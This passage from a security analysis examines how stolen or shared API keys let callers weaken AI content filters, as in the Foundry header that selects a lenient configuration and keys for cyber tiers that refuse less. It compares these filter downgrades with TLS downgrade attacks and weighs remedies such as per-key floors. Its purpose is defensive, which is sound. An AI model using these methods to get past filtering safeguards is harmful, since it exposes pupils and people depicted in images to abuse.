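- New keys from AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, are now "auth keys". Google's *Using Gemini API keys* explains that each one acts under the identity of a service account, which is a login for a program, and works only for Gemini by default.
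- Google also planned to reject all the older "standard" keys in September 2026.

After the June change, standard keys with explicit restrictions still worked. If a key permitted both Maps and Gemini, anyone who found it in a public page could still use it to access both. Rejecting all standard keys would close this gap.

Standard keys "don't identify a caller", according to a copy of Google's documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published in June. Firebase's App Check, which tests whether requests come from the genuine app, wouldn't have helped, because someone with a copied key can call Gemini without going through Firebase.

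The exposed keys show that a key can gain permissions long after its owner has published it or stored it carelessly. They didn't give anyone an unusual filter tier, since current Gemini models apply no adjustable filtering by default, but keys in Foundry could gain access to weaker filters in the same way. When an administrator adds a lenient configuration to a resource, every existing key for that resource can probably use it, including one that a developer copied into a test script two years earlier.

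### Resold access

Criminals are still buying access to models from unauthorised sellers. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

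The quoted warning groups attacks that used resellers with those that used open models, and it leaves unclear how the resellers get their access. They could be using stolen keys, as Storm-2139 did, or opening accounts under false names. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported in July that underground marketplaces sold altered models and AI hacking services. That trade is related, but it isn't evidence of stolen keys.

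Open models also reduce the need to steal keys. An attacker who runs one on their own computer has no provider to filter or monitor the requests. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that the safeguards on the older open models attackers use are easy to overcome. A stolen key is therefore most useful to someone who wants a better model than the open ones, or who wants another person to pay. Keys with access to an approved cybersecurity tier might be the most attractive to steal, because the tier can include a specialised model that refuses far less.

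Attackers are also finding exposed keys faster. The NCSC warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An owner who discovers a leak the next morning may already be too late. The NCSC added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

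### What a thief inherits

A thief gets whatever the stolen credential allows, so the victim's setup determines how much filtering remains. The providers' documentation implies the following:

| Stolen credential | Weakest filtering the thief can get |
|---|---|
| Foundry API key | Probably the weakest configuration stored in the resource |
| Gemini API key | No adjustable filtering, the default for every caller |
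| Bedrock credential, with an enforced guardrail that checks everything | The enforced guardrail |
| OpenAI key from a project with Daybreak | The tier that the owner switched on for the project |
| Claude key from a workspace with Defense Access | Defense Access, until the key expires |

A stolen key for an approved tier is a particular risk because it lets the thief skip the review. A security firm may have spent two weeks proving its accreditation and its control over staff devices, but its key will usually work for anyone who has it. One exception is OpenAI's most capable cyber model, which is restricted to approved network addresses, so a copied key doesn't work from anywhere else.

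Stealing many keys also improves a thief's chances of finding a weak tier. Suppose 2% of customers have one and a reseller holds keys from 50 customers chosen at random. The chance that at least one key opens a weak tier is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The 2% is invented because providers don't publish the real share, but a reseller with many keys is more dangerous than someone who finds a single key.

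Microsoft normally stores prompts and completions for up to 30 days so that it can investigate abuse. It stores none for customers that have turned off abuse monitoring with its approval, so it also would not store those of a thief using such a customer's key.

The victim's good reputation may also give the thief more time. A few hundred unusual requests are probably easier to spot in a new account than among a large company's millions of ordinary ones. Once Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain. If Microsoft suspends the account instead, an innocent company's chatbot could go offline.

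### Comparing the remedies

Customers and providers can limit how long a stolen credential works, what it opens, or how long the theft goes unnoticed.

**Short-lived credentials** expire on their own. If a thief copies a one-hour credential at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. Google's own exposed key had been public for at least 33 months when Truffle Security reported the problem. A one-hour credential would have expired long before anyone searched a web archive for it.

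Expiring credentials don't help much if the thief controls the machine that requests each new one, and they take more work to set up than keys. Microsoft recommends Entra ID logins instead of keys, but keys are still the default for most Azure services. Customers who keep using keys can replace them regularly by hand, but every program that uses an old key will fail until someone updates it.

**Limiting keys to specific services** would have prevented the Google problem, because a Maps key would not have worked for Gemini. This suits keys that have to be public and so can't expire every hour. It would not have stopped Storm-2139, which used stolen keys for the service Microsoft had issued them for.

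Leon argues that public and secret uses need different types of key, and a similar argument supports **separate keys** for strict and lenient filters. Suppose the school software company runs its pupils' chatbot on 40 servers and its teachers' tool on two. If all 42 share one Foundry key, a thief who steals it from any of them can use the Teachers configuration. With separate resources and keys, the thief would have to steal from one of the two teachers' servers, which the company can guard more closely.

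OpenAI's projects already separate cyber access in roughly this way. But the company has more keys to manage, and a developer in a hurry may use the lenient key everywhere.

**Alerts on a change of tier** would tell the customer when a caller used a weaker filter than usual. If the pupils' chatbot had only ever used Pupils, one call with Teachers would be a strong warning sign. An application that regularly switches between tiers would produce many false alarms. No major provider appears to document such an alert, and customers may struggle to build one. Microsoft's sample response doesn't name the configuration that applied, and Google notes that its usage metrics for service accounts don't record requests made with auth keys.

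The remedies would have helped to different degrees in the two cases, and in a hypothetical one in which a thief uses a stolen key to request a weaker tier:

| Remedy | Storm-2139 | Exposed Google keys | Stolen key used to request a weaker tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Would probably have shortened each theft | Impractical for a key in a public page | Limit how long the thief has |
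| Keys limited by service | No help | Would have prevented the problem | No help |
| Separate keys per tier | No evidence that they would have helped | No help | Limit the thief to that key's tier |
| Alerts on a change of tier | No evidence that they would have helped | No help | Reveal the theft if the tier is unusual for that key |

A spending limit might have helped the Gemini customers more than any alert about filters. The developer who reported $82,000 in charges over 48 hours lost an average of more than $1,700 an hour, so a cap of $500 a day would have taken effect within the first hour and prevented most of the loss. A cap wouldn't protect the people in the images, though, because a thief can do serious harm with a few cheap requests.

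For a company with a weak filter tier, separating the keys is probably the best first step. It reduces the number of machines from which someone could steal access to the weak tier, and it works even if nobody notices a theft. Making the weak tier's key short-lived is a sensible second step, and it is easier once only a few machines need that key.

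## How far the TLS comparison holds

The more choice a service gives callers over filtering, the more someone with a stolen key can weaken a customer's filtering. The services described so far differ in how much choice they give, and in whether the customer can tell afterwards which filter ran.

| Service | Who sets the strictness | How settings combine | If the request sets nothing | Floor | Does the reply identify the filter? |
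|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | An administrator, or a caller who names a stored configuration | Override | The deployment's configuration applies | None documented, beyond the weakest stored configuration | No, it gives only results by category |
| Gemini API | The caller | The request decides | No adjustable filtering | Only for a few severe harms | No, it gives at most ratings or the reason for a block |
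| Amazon Bedrock with an enforced guardrail | An administrator, though callers can add safeguards | Strictest wins | The enforced guardrail applies | The enforced guardrail | Yes |
| FLUX | The caller | The request decides | A tolerance of 2 | The highest tolerance the model accepts | It lists only the categories behind a block |

AWS tells customers to look in the response for information about the enforced guardrail, so they can confirm that it ran.

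### Applying the definition of a downgrade

Under the definition that Bhargavan and colleagues gave for TLS, a downgrade happens when two honest computers end up in a different mode from the one they would have chosen without interference. The parts of this definition have rough counterparts in an AI service:

| | TLS | Adjustable content filters |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Version, cipher suite and key size | A threshold for each category, for prompts and completions |
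| Whose preference counts | The client's and the server's | The customer's, within the provider's limits |
| Attacker | Someone on the network between the two computers | Usually the caller |
| Who suffers | The people using the connection | Often someone else, such as a pupil or a person in a picture |

Suppose a thief has the school software company's Foundry key and calls the pupils' deployment, naming the lenient Teachers configuration in the header. The header overrides the deployment's setting, so the function that predicts the normal outcome gives

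Nego(header: Teachers, deployment: Pupils) = Teachers

The thief gets the Teachers filter, which is the predicted result, so this is not a downgrade under the formal definition. Nobody tampered with the negotiation, and Foundry's rule gives the caller the final choice.

A definition of a filter downgrade would have to compare the strictness applied with what the responsible party intended. Let s be the strictness the service applied, and m(c) the minimum the responsible party intended for caller c. A filter downgrade occurs when s < m(c).

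The service may be unable to work out m(c), because it depends on who is really calling and why. If the pupils' chatbot and the teachers' tool share a key, the chatbot can send a request identical to one that would be proper from the teachers' tool. The service can't detect this downgrade by checking the request's contents. If each application had its own key, the service could use the key to look up the right minimum.

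Researchers have applied the downgrade idea to routers, which choose a model for each query. *RerouteGuard* (2026) studies attempts to steer harmful queries to a weaker or unfiltered model, and *False Floors* (2026) considers an adversary who can force some requests onto a cheaper model. No published study appears to apply the idea to request-level filter settings.

### A taxonomy built for TLS

Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018), in *What's in a Downgrade?*, classified fifteen downgrade attacks by four properties:

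- **Element:** what the attacker weakens, which can be an algorithm, the protocol version or the whole TLS layer.
- **Vulnerability:** whether the flaw lies in the implementation, the design or the trust model, meaning the way the parties share keys and rely on one another.
- **Method:** whether the attacker modifies, drops or injects messages.
- **Damage:** whether the attack breaks a guarantee such as secrecy, or only leaves the parties with a less desirable mode.

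Here is how some of the AI cases fit:

| Case | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with a shared Foundry key names Teachers | Threshold | Trust model | None of the three | Weakened |
| An app sends Gemini no thresholds | All adjustable filtering | Design | None of the three | Weakened |
| Foundry's filter is down | The whole filter | Design | None of the three | Weakened |
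| A Foundry agent skips its model's filter, as one customer reported | The whole filter | Probably implementation | None of the three | Weakened |

The "trust model" entry follows the taxonomy's treatment of DROWN, an attack that could defeat even a strong RSA key if an obsolete SSL 2.0 server also used it. Alashwali and Rasmussen attributed the weakness to the shared key, not to the protocol or its code. A company that uses one Foundry key for both strict and lenient applications takes a similar risk.

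The methods used in TLS downgrade attacks don't apply to client requests for weaker filtering because they all involve an outsider who interferes with other people's messages. A thief with a stolen API key sends a valid request, and a careless developer doesn't interfere with anyone's messages either.

A faulty or compromised gateway that handles a company's AI requests is a closer match for the TLS attacker. The taxonomy includes a web equivalent, proxies that split an encrypted connection in two. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10% to 40% of proxied connections offered cryptography known to be broken. If a gateway mistakenly dropped the safety settings from a Gemini request, adjustable filtering would be off even though the developer had configured it correctly.

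Thirteen of the fifteen TLS attacks broke a guarantee outright. A content filter isn't guaranteed to catch everything, so all the AI cases fall under "weakened". That label can understate the harm, because a single intimate image of a real person can do lasting damage.

### Where the comparison works

TLS servers kept export suites for a few old clients, and attackers then used those suites against modern browsers. Alashwali and Rasmussen stress that a downgrade can succeed even if only one side supports weak choices. The same is true of AI services. The pupils' chatbot can be downgraded to the Teachers configuration even if it has no code for that configuration, as long as Foundry stores it.

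Bhargavan and colleagues wanted protocols that let an operator prevent attacks on a mode just by deactivating the configurations that lead to it. Foundry's header doesn't appear to let administrators do this for a single deployment, because a caller can probably still choose Teachers until someone deletes it from the resource. With Bedrock's enforced guardrails, a lenient guardrail can exist without weakening a strict account's filter.

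Researchers could count the sites that still depended on SSL 3.0 by scanning public web servers. It is harder to measure how many people need weaker AI filtering, because outsiders can't see the filter settings in customers' accounts. Only the providers could produce a similar count.

Old clients delay enforcement in both settings, but a developer who wants to turn on Firebase's template-only mode has more control over them than a website operator had over visitors' browsers. The developer wrote every version of the app, can count the users still on each one, and can build an update prompt into the next release.

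The comparison also holds for silent fallback. Many mail servers use TLS when they can but send messages unencrypted if the attempt fails. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite evidence that corrupted commands prevented encryption at more than 41,000 mail servers. They treat this fallback as a design flaw because the mail protocol doesn't require TLS.

Microsoft makes a similar choice when it lets requests complete without filtering during an outage. But an attacker on the network can make a mail server's TLS attempt fail, whereas Microsoft attributes its fallback to a filter that is down or too slow.

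### Where the comparison breaks down

Both honest sides of a TLS connection want strong encryption, but an AI caller may want a weak filter. This rules out some of the best TLS defences. Bhargavan and colleagues found three common patterns:

- signing the negotiation with strong long-term keys, as SSH does
- authenticating the negotiation afterwards with the newly agreed key, as older versions of TLS do
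- accepting only modes on an approved list

Signing and authentication can show that nobody altered a request in transit. They don't help against someone using stolen credentials, because the service receives exactly the request that person wrote.

An approved list can help because it limits what even a genuine credential can obtain. Amazon's condition key for guardrails works this way. But the list needs to specify what each option does, and names alone may not be enough. TLS False Start, which lets a client send data before the handshake finishes, approved cipher suites by name, regardless of key strength. An attacker could therefore record a connection that used a weak key and break it later. In Microsoft Foundry, an administrator can edit a custom configuration without changing its name, so a list of approved names could end up allowing weaker thresholds. Numbered guardrail versions in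 Bedrock avoid this because nobody can edit them.

An AI provider runs the filter on its own machines, so it can also raise the minimum strictness without requiring customers to update their software. A TLS server that refuses old versions, by contrast, cuts off clients that support nothing newer. Black Forest Labs rejects FLUX requests above the maximum tolerance, but a provider could instead apply the maximum and process the request.

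Strong encryption delivers the same web page as weak encryption, but a stricter filter changes which answers people receive and blocks more legitimate work. Microsoft covers blocked legitimate content in its troubleshooting guide and suggests testing different severity levels.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful. A lenient tier blocks 30 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, while a strict tier blocks 40 harmful messages and 60 harmless ones. The strict tier therefore stops 10 more harmful messages but also blocks 50 more harmless ones. A school might accept that trade. A psychologist's documentation software processes almost no harmful messages, so the strict tier would add nearly as many false blocks there while stopping few additional harmful messages.

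Providers can't simply abolish weak tiers. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that when a protocol isn't flexible enough, application developers build their own workarounds, such as retrying with older versions. AI customers who can't adjust a filter may likewise move to another provider, or to an open model that has no filter. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a filtering platform, presents the ability to set a different policy for each request as an advantage, for example to let a creative-writing service turn off political filtering. Someone who has stolen the service's key could use the same flexibility to weaken its filtering.

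A content filter is also less reliable than strong encryption, even at full strength. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports how well two filter models followed custom policies, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the filter flags. The F1 scores, which combine the two, ranged from 0.68 to 1.00 depending on the model and the policy. Nemotron scored 0.72 on a policy for a game. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed 28% of violations and 28% of its flags were wrong.

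Letting the model reason before answering raised the game score to 0.83 but lowered its score on a film policy from 0.86 to 0.73. Preventing every downgrade would therefore not stop the filter from making mistakes. Logjam let an attacker read a connection that should have been private, whereas downgrading a filter usually makes it err more often than it already did.

### Requests that can only tighten the filter

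Some web standards define settings that can make a restriction stricter but not weaker. *The "safe" HTTP Preference* (Nottingham, 2019) describes a header that a browser can send to request a website's safe mode. The header has no opposite value, so a request can't use it to ask for less filtering. If the user has turned safe mode off on the site but the browser sends the header, the site should apply the safer setting, because a parent or administrator may have locked the browser's setting and a child shouldn't be able to undo it on the site.

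Nottingham warns that the preference is "not a secure mechanism". Anyone who can alter the request can remove the header, so browsers must send it only over encrypted connections. Websites might also use it to identify children. Each site decides what "safe" means, and a malicious site could respond with worse content.

The IESG, which approves internet standards, refused to put the preference on the standards track. Its concerns included that "safe" was vague and that there was no way to know whether a site had applied the preference. The specification's sample reply does include a confirmation. The IESG still declined after revisions, and Nottingham published the document independently.

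If the header is missing, the site's ordinary setting applies, so a tighten-only rule guarantees only as much filtering as that setting provides. Current Gemini models already follow such a rule in a trivial sense, because their filter is off by default and a request can only tighten it.

Under Nottingham's specification, sites should keep a cached unsafe page from reaching a browser that requested safe content. A company that caches AI answers to save money would need a similar safeguard, so that pupils don't receive answers generated under the Teachers configuration.

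The other example is Content Security Policy (CSP), which lets a website restrict where its pages can load scripts, images and other material from. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) explains that a browser must enforce every policy a page has, so adding a policy "can only further restrict" the page. In its example, one policy allows scripts from three sources and another allows only one of them, so the browser loads scripts only from that one.

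In early design notes, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered five ways to resolve a conflict between policies. They resemble the choices an AI provider faces when a request and a stored setting disagree:

| Option for web policies | Equivalent for an AI filter |
|---|---|
| Allow nothing | Reject the request |
| Allow everything | Run no filter |
| Use the first policy | Keep the stored setting and ignore the request |
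| Use the second policy | Let the request override the stored setting, as in Foundry |
| Allow only what both policies allow | Apply the strictest settings, as in Bedrock |

Mozilla chose the last option partly because the people who run a network often aren't the people who write its websites. Administrators could set a general policy, and developers could tighten it but not relax it. Amazon's organisation-wide guardrails divide responsibility in the same way.

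During the work on Content Security Policy (CSP), Barth (2011) argued for using only the first policy instead of combining several. He thought combining them added complexity and would constrain later features, because some future settings might have no obvious order from weak to strong.

AI filters already have settings that can't be ranked by strictness. Suppose one Gemini setting considers only the probability of harm and blocks medium and high ratings, while another also considers severity and blocks only high ratings. Only the first would block a text with medium probability and low severity, and only the second would block one with low probability and high severity. A service could still run both and block whatever either one blocks.

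The implementation also has to follow the strictest-wins rule. In an old bug report, a Mozilla user reported that the second of two policies replaced the first, although the standard required the browser to combine them. An administrator who relies on the rule should therefore test it with a request for a weaker setting.

W3C's *Content Security Policy* draft on embedded enforcement lets a page require a minimum policy for any page embedded in it. The browser loads the embedded page only if its policy is at least as strict. An AI request could similarly specify the weakest filter the customer will accept, and fail if the provider can't apply one at least that strict. This would protect customers from weaker filtering during an outage, but not from someone who stole their credentials, who could leave the requirement out.

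### What this would cost customers that need exceptions

Strict rules can encourage administrators to choose weak settings. *CCSP*, by Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi, describes this problem in Content Security Policy (CSP). Developers struggle to predict everything a page's scripts will load, and a list of allowed sources that is too strict breaks the page. Many developers therefore write very loose lists, some of which allow scripts from any site. The researchers collected CSP violations from the 100,000 most popular websites and found that they were pervasive.

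A strictest-wins rule could have the same effect on AI customers. Suppose 95% of a school company's requests come from pupils, who need level 3, and 5% come from teachers, who need level 1. To serve both groups from one account, the company has to store level 1, because a request can't go lower than the stored setting. The pupils' chatbot must then specify level 3 every time, and if it omits the setting, pupils get level 1. Under an override rule, the company could have stored level 3, and pupils would still get level 3 after the same mistake. Strictest-wins is safer only if the company does the extra work to separate the two groups.

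Calzavara and colleagues propose that a page start with a strict policy and let certain outside scripts relax it, within a limit the page's owner sets. In their example, the limit allows any script sent over HTTPS and images from anywhere. The outside script needs one more script and images from one site, so the browser adds only those permissions.

An AI provider could adapt this idea by storing a strict default and a separate floor for each key. If a request specifies level r with key k, the effective strictness is max(r, floor(k)). If the request specifies nothing, the default applies. With a default of 3, the school company would get these results:

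| Key | Floor | Request | Effective strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' chatbot | 3 | Nothing | 3 |
| Pupils' chatbot | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Teachers' tool | 1 | Nothing | 3 |
| Teachers' tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teachers' tool, stolen key | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Teachers could get their exception without a second account, and a forgotten setting would never weaken the filter. A thief with the teachers' key could still reach level 1, but one with the chatbot's key couldn't go below level 3. The company would have to maintain a floor for each key and prevent ordinary keys from changing it.

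Some existing systems come close. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme lets an owner turn on a weaker tier for one project, and newer models apply that tier only to requests that specify it. Amazon's permission system can require a different guardrail for each role in an account, but a request that doesn't specify a guardrail fails instead of getting a strict default.

A minimum filtering level for each key wouldn't help customers that need less filtering than the provider allows. According to Microsoft's guide in December 2025, only managed customers could apply for full control of the filters, and other customers couldn't become managed customers at the time.
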